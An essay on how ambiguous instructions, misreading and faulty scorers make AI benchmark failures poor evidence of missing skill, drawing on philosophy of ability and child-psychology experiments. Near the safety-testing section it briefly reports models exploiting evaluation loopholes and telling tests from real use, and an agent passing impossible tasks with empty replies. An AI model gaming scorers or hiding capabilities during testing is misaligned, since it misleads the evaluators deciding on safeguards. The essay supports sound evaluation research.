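# Misunderstood tasks and faulty task specifications in the measurement of AI capabilities

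## What a failed test item shows, and what it leaves open

People find out what an AI system can do mainly by setting it tasks and counting how many it gets right. Schools and psychologists have long tested people in the same way, and they know that a failure can be poor evidence about the skill being tested. The instructions may have left something out, or the person may have read them in a way the tester did not intend, given the right answer in the wrong form, or been set a task with no solution. AI systems fail tests for the same reasons, and some well-known claims about what they cannot do depended on such failures.

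Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to text with more text. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. The prompt is the input a model receives. It may include worked examples, which are a few sample questions with correct answers that show the model what sort of reply the tester wants. An agent is a model that also acts, for instance by running code or clicking through web pages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code around the model that builds its prompts, processes its answers and calls its tools.

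A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking them, that testers use to compare systems. Each question or problem in it is an item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. The scorer, which marks the answer, can be a person, a program that compares the answer with a stored key, or a second language model that follows a marking scheme. The construct is the skill or trait that the tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define the construct before they pick a test.

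### From a wrong answer to a missing skill

The usual argument from a failure runs as follows.

1. The tester set the system task T.
2. The scorer marked the system's answer wrong.
3. The scorer would have marked the answer right if the system had the skill.
4. So the system lacks the skill.

Researchers usually leave this argument implicit. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis on how to estimate capabilities from test results, remarks that the field often reports benchmark results as if they were the same as general capabilities. The argument is logically valid, but it depends almost entirely on the claim that a system with the skill would have passed the item, and that claim holds only if four conditions are met.

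A hypothetical test item, meant to measure the ability to read tables, contains a list of a shop's orders and the question "How many orders came in March?"

A test item's instruction must specify the task unambiguously. If a table has one column for the date of order and another for the date of delivery, a question about which orders "came in March" has two defensible answers, but the key contains only one. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for tool-using agents, requires as part of its definition of a correct task that an agent starting from the given state and following the given instruction be able to reach the end state the scorer expects. Otherwise, the paper warns, agents may lose marks for defects in the benchmark.

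The system has to take the task to be the one the tester intended, which is instruction comprehension. The wording may be perfectly clear and the system may still count the orders for the whole spring. Testers do see something like this. For the *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a judge model sorted every attempt that scored below 0.6 under one of five labels, and one of them, "Trivialized/Misframed", covers attempts that solve a different or easier problem and silently drop constraints. The label is a little too roomy for the present purpose. A system that never registered a constraint and a system that registered it, could not meet it and quietly let it go would both end up there, and only the second has shown anything about its spatial skill. (Whether understanding the task is itself part of the skill depends on one's account of ability. For a test of table reading it presumably is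 not; for a test of following instructions it is most of what the tester wants to know.)

The system must be able to express its answer in the required form. For example, a limit on reply length can cut off a model that counts row by row before it reaches the total.

Finally, the scorer has to accept every correct answer. A program that accepts only "14" will reject "fourteen orders". In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis by Kydlíček and Gandenberger in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues count it as a true failure if the tester stated the format and the agent ignored it, which seems right.

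The task specification consists of the instruction, materials, answer format and scoring rule, and the tester is responsible for all of it. Comprehension also depends on the system, which makes it harder to check, and an audit of the specification can miss a comprehension failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the scorer had rejected a good result or because the task was impossible. They classed 122 of the 150 as genuine failures, but these include cases where the agent misinterpreted the goal, so not all of them are evidence that the agent lacked skill at using computers.

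### The loss in numbers

Suppose that the table-reading test has 1,000 items, and that the instructions specify the task clearly in 90% of them. The system understands 80% of those as intended. When it does, it counts correctly 90% of the time, so its skill is 0.9. The answer form and the scorer each let through 95% of the correct answers that reach them. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having gone well, so we can multiply them.

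| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Items left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction fixes the task | 0.90 | 900 |
| The system takes the task as intended | 0.80 | 720 |
| The system solves the task (the skill) | 0.90 | 648 |
| The required form lets it give the answer | 0.95 | 616 |
| The scorer accepts the answer | 0.95 | 585 |

None of the obstacles looks large by itself, but together they reduce the score to about 65% of the skill, whatever the skill is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.65). A system with a skill of 90% therefore scores about 58.5%.

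Of the 415 wrong marks, only 72, about one in six, are cases where the system understood a clear item and then miscounted. A weak system with a skill of 0.3 would score 19.5% on the same test, and 504 of its 805 wrong marks, or 63%, would come from miscounting. A weak system's wrong mark is therefore much more likely to reflect a lack of the tested skill than a strong system's. If models improve at the tested skills faster than the tests improve, and faster than the models improve at reading instructions, a growing share of their remaining failures will have causes other than a lack of those skills.

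Nobody can infer a system's skill from its score alone. A system with a skill of 0.65 also scores 58.5% on a cleaner test whose obstacles together remove a tenth of the marks it would otherwise earn. The same problem affects comparisons between systems. A second system that has the same skill of 0.9 but takes 95% of the clear instructions as intended, instead of 80%, scores 69.4% on the original test. The eleven-point gap is a comprehension confound, a difference in scores that comes from understanding the task but that readers would mistake for a difference in skill.

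The arithmetic assumes that the items a system misreads are no harder than the rest. This is probably untrue of real tests, because hard problems often need long instructions, which are easier to misread. The items that survive the first two steps would then be the easier ones, and even a perfect correction for misreading would show only the system's skill on easy material.

### When the score is too high

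Zhu and colleagues reduce the requirements to two. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the target capability, and the scorer should return a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. The four conditions above protect the "if" direction, in which an agent with the capability passes. When the "only if" direction fails, systems get credit for skills they lack.

The clearest case Zhu and colleagues report comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should recognise this and decline, but the scorer also passed an agent that returned empty replies. That agent looked up no fare rules, yet it scored 38% on the airline tasks.

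Lax scoring offsets the losses in the table more for the weak system than for the strong one. Suppose that one in five of the items lost along the chain is marked correct anyway, through a lucky guess or a careless check. The strong system rises from 58.5% to 66.8%, still far below its skill of 90%. The weak system rises from 19.5% to 35.6%, which is above its skill of 30%. The test then makes the gap between the two systems look smaller than it is, because it underrates the strong system and overrates the weak one.

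Memorised answers also raise scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on what test scores mean, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with items copied from a popular tutorial site. The scores are stable and the benchmark passes every internal check, but the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data, so the benchmark measures recall of particular solutions. Researchers call this contamination and watch for it closely.

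Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given test. A student who cheats may perform well without competence, and one who knows the material may fail out of anxiety. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives both examples and observes that experimental psychologists use the distinction to question both good and bad results, while people who study language models use it almost only to discount good ones. Audits of recorded failures, such as the one by Dong and colleagues, have since begun to correct this imbalance.

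### Errors that more items do not remove

Scores also vary by chance. A model may answer the same question correctly on one trial and incorrectly on the next, and a different sample of questions would have given a different total. Testers can reduce this kind of error by collecting more data. For a score of 58.5%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points either way with 500 items and about 0.4 with 50,000.

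The extra items give a more precise estimate of a system's accuracy on questions of this kind. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It shows that the second is more uncertain because it must account for which questions were included in the set. Neither accuracy is the same as the skill the test is meant to measure. If the similar questions have similarly unclear instructions, the test with 50,000 items will place the strong system within half a point of 58.5%, even though its skill is 90%.

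The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter writes the difference as a sum. For model i on item j,

Y_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j N_i + z_ij

where Y is the response, θ is the construct, N is some irrelevant influence such as sensitivity to formatting, and z is whatever is peculiar to that model's encounter with that item. The weights λ and γ express how strongly the item depends on each. Averaging over many items wears z down. It leaves N alone, because N enters many items at once, and the variation it produces is what test theorists call construct-irrelevant variance. When testers can observe N they can deal with it: if models favour option A, the tester shuffles the options. When N is hidden, a single test cannot separate it from θ. A tendency to misread a certain kind of instruction will usually be hidden, at least until somebody reads the answers.

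Unrelated faults can also add up. A capable system loses a mark to a missing date in one item and another to a wrong answer key elsewhere, and such faults hardly ever gain it a mark, so their average effect is to lower its score. Repeating the test does not reveal the problem, because a system that misreads the same instruction in the same way every time will produce consistent results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, the textbook that contains the chapter, notes that a systematic bias, such as a judge model's preference for answers in a certain position, can be statistically reliable and so escape an analysis of reliability.

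### Why underrating is the costly mistake in safety testing

Companies and governments use capability tests partly to decide which models are too dangerous to release without extra protection. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which include measures the company plans to take as its models become more capable, such as restricting access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

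Ruling out a capability means arguing from failed items, so it requires all four conditions. Suppose a company requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches 70% on a dangerous skill. The strong system from the example has a skill of 90% but scores 58.5%, so the company releases it without them. If the test had erred upwards instead, the company would have paid for safeguards it did not need or delayed a product. Either would have hurt the company, but it could have reversed the decision once it had better evidence. A company that underrates the model may learn of its mistake when someone misuses the model. Which error is more dangerous depends on the use; for a hospital choosing diagnostic software, it is an inflated score.

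Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A misread instruction can also hide a capability, even when the model does neither. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats checking for this as a routine part of good testing. Its guidance recommends refining instructions to reduce ambiguity and reading the transcripts of failed runs for misinterpreted instructions and formatting errors. It also recommends that evaluators reword prompts using one set of items and take the final score from another, since a prompt tuned on the scored items can fit them too closely and misstate the capability.

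## Where understanding the task fits in an account of ability

Whether understanding an instruction is part of a skill depends partly on what it means to be able to do something, which philosophers have disagreed about for more than a century. Their best-known proposal is the conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore put forward in 1912. On this view, S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to. For example, a woman at her desk can swim because she would swim if she tried, assuming there were water.

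The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) gives counterexamples to the view that people are able to do exactly what they would do if they tried. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose to, so he seems unable to take one even though he would if he tried. In the opposite case, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, though she presumably had the ability to make it. Some later versions of the view deal with the golfer by considering more than one attempt. Jaster's version (2020) requires the person to succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to act.

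The analysis appeals to testers because it lets them interpret failure. If S repeatedly tries and fails to do A, S cannot do A. But this inference holds only if S was trying to do A. A system that misreads its instruction is trying to do something else, so its failure does not test the conditional. For example, a system that counts deliveries when the tester wanted orders may have counted the deliveries correctly.

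### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI. To avoid assuming that a language model has intentions, they replace trying with the requirement that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output meets this requirement. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for sampling the model's replies.

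They suggest changing the input in two ways to check whether an output is directed at a task. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester asks for the sum of 23 and 34. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets the original sum right, but it will still answer 57 when the numbers change.

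Harding and Sharadin use the test to expose successes that come from coincidence or memory, but it can also expose misreadings. Suppose the tester wanted a count of orders placed in March, and the system counted deliveries made in March. If the tester moves one order date from March to April, the correct answer changes but the system's answer does not. If the tester moves one delivery date instead, only the system's answer changes. The two results show the tester that the system was doing a different task, counting deliveries.

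Their evaluation procedure then discards every output not directed at the task and judges the model on the rest. In the table-reading example above, the strong system understood 720 of the 1,000 items as intended and earned 585 marks. Discarding the other 280 items raises its score from 58.5% to 81%, and the remaining gap to its true skill of 90% comes from the answer form and the scorer.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking for intermediate steps raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. So if worked examples improve a score, some of the gain may come from better comprehension of the task, though examples can also show the model how to solve the problem.

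Using this test to discard outputs can lead testers to mistake incompetence for a different aim. A model that is adding, but badly, might answer 56 to one wording and 58 to the next. Because its answer changed when only the phrasing did, the tester classes it as not adding and discards the failures that reveal its weakness. Harding and Sharadin present the test as one possible check, call it coarse, and allow that testers may have to look at the model's internal workings instead.

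They also advise caution when a model attempts the task on only a narrow range of items, because this leaves little evidence. As an extreme case, they discuss a hypothetical model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt could get it to try to produce any. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Lehrer's example of the red sweet raises the same difficulty, as would a model that misread a certain kind of instruction under every wording.

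### Maisy and the safe

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, discusses a woman called Maisy who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, 448-961-5237. She can dial any number, including that one, so in one sense she can open the safe, but in the more natural sense she cannot. Schwarz says she can open it "effectively" but not "transparently". Roughly, someone can do a thing transparently if she can do it simply by deciding to, because she knows what she would have to do. Maisy has the skill and the opportunity but lacks the information.

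AI systems are in Maisy's position when a benchmark's scorer requires something that the instructions leave out. An agent can save its results under any file name, but it has no way of knowing which name the scorer requires if the instructions don't give it.

Still, Maisy understands her task. She tries to open the safe and fails, so her case tests the conditional analysis, which gives the natural answer that she cannot open it. To turn this into a case of misunderstanding, suppose somebody gives her a card showing both the combination and the safe's serial number, and tells her to dial the number on the card. She dials the serial number correctly. The safe stays shut, but that is no evidence that she is bad at dialling.

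Another of Schwarz's characters, Dotty, is in a room whose only door is unlocked, but she believes it is locked, so she does not try it. Schwarz argues that she can still open it, because if someone told her that she could, she would know what to do. Telling Maisy that she can open the safe would not help her. This suggests a rough way to sort failures, by asking whether a true remark about the task would have been enough, without any help in carrying it out.

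### Three places to put understanding

One view is that understanding the request is part of the capability. Schwarz's account of advice supports this view. He argues that advice only makes sense if the person has some idea how to follow it, so there is no point in advising Maisy to open the safe, although it would be reasonable to advise her to dial 448-961-5237. People use language models by telling them what to do, so if a model cannot get from the request to the right action, it cannot do the task as far as the user is concerned.

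The problem with this view is that it makes having a skill depend on how the task is described. In another of Schwarz's examples, Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but does not know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. If someone asks him to play Eddie's favourite piece, he will not know what to play. This does not show that he lacks skill at the piano, but a test that posed every request in this way would give him a very low mark for piano playing.

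Another view treats understanding as an enabling condition, which a system needs in order to show a capability but which is not part of that capability. Harding and Sharadin compare this to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but fails when the room is badly lit. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf count a demand of this kind as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capability being measured. Requiring a pianist to know people's favourite pieces is an auxiliary demand because that knowledge has nothing to do with playing the piano.

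This view has the advantage that testers can turn it into a measurement. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, defines a model's capability on a task under different states of its prerequisites:

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

Here X = 1 means that the model succeeds at the task, and do(A = a) means that the tester sets the prerequisites to state a. The tester can leave the prerequisites alone, supply them correctly or corrupt them. If a correct reading of the instruction counts as a prerequisite, the strong system in the table-reading example solves 72% of the clear items (0.8 × 0.9) when the tester leaves its reading alone and 90% when the tester supplies the correct one. Misreading therefore lowers its score by 18 percentage points.

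Word problems in algebra are harder to fit into this account. Most of the work is turning the story into an equation, which involves both understanding the problem and doing the mathematics. If the tester supplies the correct reading, there may be little left to solve. Similarly, if Maisy's test was supposed to measure safecracking, giving her the combination ruins it because it leaves her nothing difficult to do.

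A third view is that a capability exists only relative to a stated way of posing the task. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities from one model to another, defines a capability in terms of a set of problems Q and a set of prompts P. A model has the capability if its average score

E[m(M; q, p)]

over problems q from Q and prompts p from P stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A definition like this gives other researchers something definite to check. It also fits ordinary speech. As Schwarz points out, whether Charley "can play the piano" while his arm is broken depends on whether the speaker is counting the arm. And sometimes the wording is all that matters: if customers can only pick questions from a fixed menu, a company has little reason to care how its model would respond to others.

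But a company might test a model for a dangerous skill and find that it fails with the standard prompts but succeeds after one worked example. On a strict version of the relative view, the model lacks one capability and has another, and that fully describes its ability. The company still has to decide whether to release the model, and a malicious user can choose any prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* in effect reflects this when it distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire.

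For most capability tests, it seems best to treat understanding the task as an enabling condition, because when testers name a skill such as table reading, they usually mean the skill itself. This approach fails when the construct cannot be separated from reading the request, and comprehension should then count as part of what the test measures. Testers should report their prompts either way. A claim about what a model does with one set of prompts is useful as long as readers do not assume it holds for every other set.

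### Competence without performance

The enabling-condition view resembles the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965 for knowledge of language. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", and they can't follow sentences with too many nested clauses. Chomsky proposed that these speakers still know the grammar and that their errors come from limits on things like attention and memory.

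In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines should allow, as developmental psychologists already do, that a failure may not reflect a lack of knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall. They may drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

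One of Firestone's examples concerns image classifiers, programs that assign each picture a label from a fixed list. Some of them confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as crossword puzzles or other familiar objects, and researchers took this as a sign that machines see very differently from people. However, the classifiers could not answer that a picture showed nothing in particular. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of labels, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance. Much of the apparent difference in vision therefore came from giving people and machines different tasks.

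Another example is less convincing. Classifiers given a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin tended to label it "elephant", whereas people label it "cat". Geirhos and colleagues retrained such networks on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object, and the networks began to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but that their original training had not required it. Harding and Sharadin, however, count a retrained model as a new model. On their view, the result shows what this type of network can learn, but not that the original networks had the ability. They do allow that if retraining is quick and takes few resources, this is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability.

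Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of some competence always means lacking that competence. In one of their examples, people had more help than models in understanding the task. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no introduction to the task. In 2023 Lampinen gave models a few examples first, and the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

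To avoid assuming that a model has knowledge in the human sense, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. If ideal conditions include a correct understanding of the instruction, then understanding it is by definition not part of any competence, even competence at following instructions. Their requirement that an auxiliary demand be independent of the construct prevents this, but someone must then describe the construct before anyone can classify the failures.

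The allowance must also apply equally to people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should excuse slips in people but not in models. If temporary interference can hide a model's competence, researchers may have to discount some of its errors as well. If human competence is closer to human performance than linguists have assumed, human errors should count too. Either policy would be consistent, but comparing a model's actual score with an idealised human's distorts the comparison. Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. By 2026 the general point had appeared in a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, which warns against both reading human traits into a model too easily and dismissing a capacity because it looks unfamiliar.

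### Whether any failure can be excused

One objection to this account is that if every failure can be put down to misunderstanding, no evidence could ever show that a system lacks a capability. For example, a developer might claim that a model can plan and, when it fails a planning test, say that it misread the instructions. If the testers reword the instructions and the model fails again, the developer can give the same explanation.

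The objection fails because a specific misunderstanding has consequences that a tester can look for, so the word is more than a name for whatever went wrong. If the system in the table-reading test counted deliveries, its answers should match the number of deliveries in this table and in others like it. If its answers don't match the orders, the deliveries or anything else the question could have meant, the claim that it misunderstood has no support. Harding and Sharadin also want testers to register the check in advance, so that no one can choose a favourable one after seeing the results.

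Testers can check for misreading by supplying the correct reading and seeing whether the failure goes away. If a model restates the task correctly, works from that restatement and still gets the answer wrong, misreading is a poor explanation. Testing several similar items also helps. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for weakness across groups of similar items rather than diagnosing it from a single failure. The items in each group need different wordings, though, or the model may misunderstand them all in the same way.

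Millière and Rathkopf think that the most direct evidence comes from inside the model, where researchers may be able to see whether some other process interfered. They caution that researchers can sometimes read information out of a network that makes no real use of it. Finding the correct interpretation of an instruction in a model's internal activity would therefore not prove that the model acted on it.

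Psychologists have made these allowances and still shown that a subject lacks an ability. When chimpanzees failed to learn spoken English, the cause might have been their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned ASL syntax. Firestone argues that we can learn much more about chimpanzees and language from this failure than from the failure to speak, because the researchers had removed the more superficial explanation, the vocal tract.

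Firestone's example from AI is a 2018 study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to tell whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain these failures, because training repeatedly showed the networks which answers were right, and the same networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other. Kim and colleagues also ruled out poor visual resolution. The finding applies to that type of network, not to machines in general, and Firestone mentions a different design that solved such problems, though inefficiently.

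The objection is partly right, though it does not show that incapacity is impossible to establish. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably in some set of background conditions, and nobody can try them all. One new prompt that produces reliable success can overturn years of failures, whereas another failure only makes incapacity a little more likely. A failure deserves more weight the harder the testers looked for a prompt that would work, and a developer who still blames the instructions should be able to say how the model interpreted them.

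## Children and adults who misunderstood the experimenter's question

Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether young children fail certain tests because they cannot reason or because they misunderstand the question. To find out, an experimenter changes one feature of the question, keeps the problem the same, and predicts who should improve and on which items. Several experiments of this kind weakened famous conclusions about children. Critics then pointed out that a new wording can raise scores for other reasons.

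### Counters, flowers and a naughty bear

In the standard test of number conservation, an experimenter lays out two equal rows of counters and asks the child whether one row has more or both have the same number. The experimenter then spreads out or pushes together one row and repeats the question. Young children tend to say the longer row now has more. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who devised the test, concluded that they judge number by appearance and do not yet grasp that moving the counters doesn't change how many there are. Children usually pass at six or seven, according to *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*. Results like this shaped the general view of preschoolers. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, observed that many specialists saw a child of five or younger as "remarkably inept".

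The wording of a question may be one source of misunderstanding. *The development of conservation of size* pointed out that "Which is bigger?" can mean "Which looks bigger?" or "Which is really bigger?" In its experiments, which used visual illusions to make objects seem to change size, most children could tell the two questions apart by about age five.

Children may also misunderstand because the experimenter asks the same question twice. When an adult asks a question, conspicuously changes something and asks again, a child may reasonably assume that the first answer no longer holds. Rose and Blank (1974) dropped the first question and asked only the second. ShortCutsTV (2011), a teaching handout, reports that six-year-olds were more likely to answer correctly this way. Samuel and Bryant later compared the two procedures with a third, in which children saw only the final arrangement and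 had to judge by its appearance. Children who heard one question after watching the change made the fewest mistakes, but older children still did better than younger ones under every procedure.

McGarrigle and Donaldson, in "Conservation accidents" (1974), kept both questions but changed the apparent reason for moving the counters. JoVE's *Piaget's Conservation Task and the Influence of Task Demands* describes a version of their method. The experimenter introduces a teddy bear that sometimes escapes from its box and spoils the game. After the child agrees that the rows are equal, the experimenter acts surprised, takes out the bear and uses its paws to push one row together. In the comparison condition, the experimenter says "Now, watch me" and moves the counters openly. Seeing an adult shorten a row on purpose may lead a child to think the second question is about length, whereas the bear's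 accident gives the child no reason to think so.

In McGarrigle and Donaldson's study, 62% of children said after the bear's accident that the rows still had the same number, compared with 16% in the other condition, according to Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation*. JoVE's demonstration with 20 children aged four to six found 62% and 12%. The difference is large, but more than a third of the answers after the accident were still wrong.

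Moore and Frye replied in 1986 that the bear might distract children. "The same" was the right answer in both conditions, so a child who watched the bear and ignored the counters would still answer correctly. So they also tested children with changes that added or removed a counter. A child who understands number should then stop saying "the same", but with the bear, children tended to miss these changes. Some of the correct answers with the bear were therefore probably due to inattention. This objection doesn't apply to Rose and Blank's result, because their procedure had no bear.

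Politzer found a similar problem in another of Piaget's tests, in which an experimenter shows a child five asters and three tulips and asks whether there are more asters or more flowers. Children under eight typically answer "more asters". Politzer's explanation, as described in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* (Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues, 2020), is that the question is ambiguous and young children read it differently from the experimenter. For instance, they may compare the asters with the other flowers. When Politzer removed the ambiguity, children succeeded at five or six. The usual test therefore placed the ability two or three years too late, though the clearer question did not show that children have it from the start.

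### Where Sally will look

The false-belief task originated when Premack and Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to understand others in terms of what they believe and want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators pointed out that correctly predicting another's behavior would not be enough to show a theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) explain why in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If there is chocolate in a basket, an observer can predict that a hungry animal will look there just by knowing where the chocolate is. The observer has to think about the animal's belief only when that belief is false, because then the belief and the facts lead to different predictions.

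Wimmer and Perner turned this idea into a test for children in 1983, with a story about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it in 1985. In their version, Sally puts an object in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket. Control questions check that the child remembers where the object was at first and knows where it is now. Leslie (2000) reports that most six-year-olds passed Wimmer and Perner's version, whereas most four-year-olds could pass the simpler one.

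The other common version uses unexpected contents. The experimenter shows the child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube and reveals a pencil, then closes it and asks what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains. In a variant, the experimenter asks what the child thought was in the tube before it was opened. Younger children tend to answer "a pencil" to both questions, even though they said "Smarties" a minute earlier.

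Three-year-olds usually answer that Sally will look in the box, where the chocolate really is. Many psychologists concluded that children of this age do not understand that beliefs can be false. But the same answer would be correct if the child thought the question was where Sally should look, or where she will look after finding the basket empty.

Siegal and Beattie (1991) tested this explanation by adding the word "first" to the question. They told children, for example, that a girl thinks her kitten is in one room when it is really in another. They asked 20 three-year-olds where she would look for the kitten and another 20 where she would look first. Each child heard two stories. Twelve children in the "look first" group answered correctly both times, compared with four in the other group.

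The word "first" might have led children to name the place where the kitten was not. If so, they would get the false-belief stories right without thinking about the girl's belief, much as a child distracted by the bear can get the conservation task right. Siegal and Beattie therefore also told stories in which the character's belief was true. A child who always named the empty room would fail these. In a second experiment with 12 children in each group, 83% of the "look first" group were right about the false belief and 83% were right about the true one.

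*Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures* (Yazdi, German and colleagues, 2006) repeated the first experiment with 194 children in Mashhad, Iran. Among three-year-olds, 17 of the 45 asked the "look first" question got both stories right, compared with 4 of the 45 asked the usual question. Among four-year-olds, the figures were 40 of 53 and 22 of 51. The "look first" wording therefore raised the success rate by roughly 30 percentage points at both ages.

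Baratgin and colleagues kept the question's wording but changed who asked it. They argue that young children see the experimenter as a kind of teacher, who asks questions to check what they know, such as where the chocolate is now. So they told Maxi's story to 62 three-year-olds and had either an adult or a small humanoid robot ask the question. They introduced the robot as ignorant and slow but keen to learn, and made the child its mentor. Significantly more children answered correctly when the robot asked. This supports the idea that children misjudge what the adult wants to know, but the experiment changed both the questioner and the child's role, so it cannot show which change made the difference.

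### Bloom and German's two reasons

Bloom and German argue against using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind, first because children need other abilities to pass it. They have to follow two characters, work out what one of them could not have seen, remember both locations of the object and understand exactly what the question means. They also have to resist the usual assumption that people's beliefs are true.

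Three-year-olds also fail two comparison tasks that do not involve beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the experimenter asks what the picture shows. In the other, the experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides the box behind a screen, then moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket in front of the screen. The child only has to say where the hidden marble is. Whatever makes three-year-olds fail these tasks could also explain their failure on the false-belief task with Sally. Older autistic children pass both comparison tasks but still fail the false-belief task, which suggests that they have a specific difficulty with beliefs.

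The second reason is that a child can understand other minds in many ways without passing the test. In a study by O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf. When they later asked a parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Two-year-olds also understand pretence and can copy what another person was trying to do, even if that person failed.

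The paper's title sounds more radical than its conclusion, which is that psychologists should keep the task but change what they infer from it. In Bloom and German's view, success would be important evidence, so a two-year-old or a chimpanzee that passed "would be big news", but failure may reveal little about what a child understands.

### How much the wording explains

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, combined 178 studies to see whether easier versions of the task removed the difference between younger and older children. In their main analysis, the proportion p of correct answers rose with age roughly as

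ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

At 44 months the right-hand side of the equation is zero, so half the answers are correct, as they would be if every child guessed. About 20% are correct at 30 months and about 75% at 56 months.

They then reasoned that if three-year-olds understand false beliefs but the usual task hides it, an easier version should help younger children more than older ones. It should also raise their scores above 50%, since children who merely stop making a consistent mistake could still be guessing. And it should work for the youngest children, not only those about to pass the ordinary version.

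Several changes did help. If half of the children pass a task, about 66% should pass when the story presents the move as a trick on the character, and 68% when the object is gone, so that its real location no longer distracts the child. But these changes helped older children as much as younger ones. Even a version that combined the most helpful features was estimated to bring scores reliably above chance only from 40 months, compared with 48 months for the ordinary task. Woolley's study, the only one of young three-year-olds to combine three such features, got 14 correct answers out of 38.

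Some of the results are also hard to explain as misunderstandings of the words. It made no difference whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. Children were just as bad at reporting their own earlier false beliefs as other people's. In a study by Flavell and colleagues, a woman called Ellie, who could not see a blue cup, told the children that she thought it was white. When asked what colour Ellie thought it was, three-year-olds tended to say blue, although they only had to repeat what she had said.

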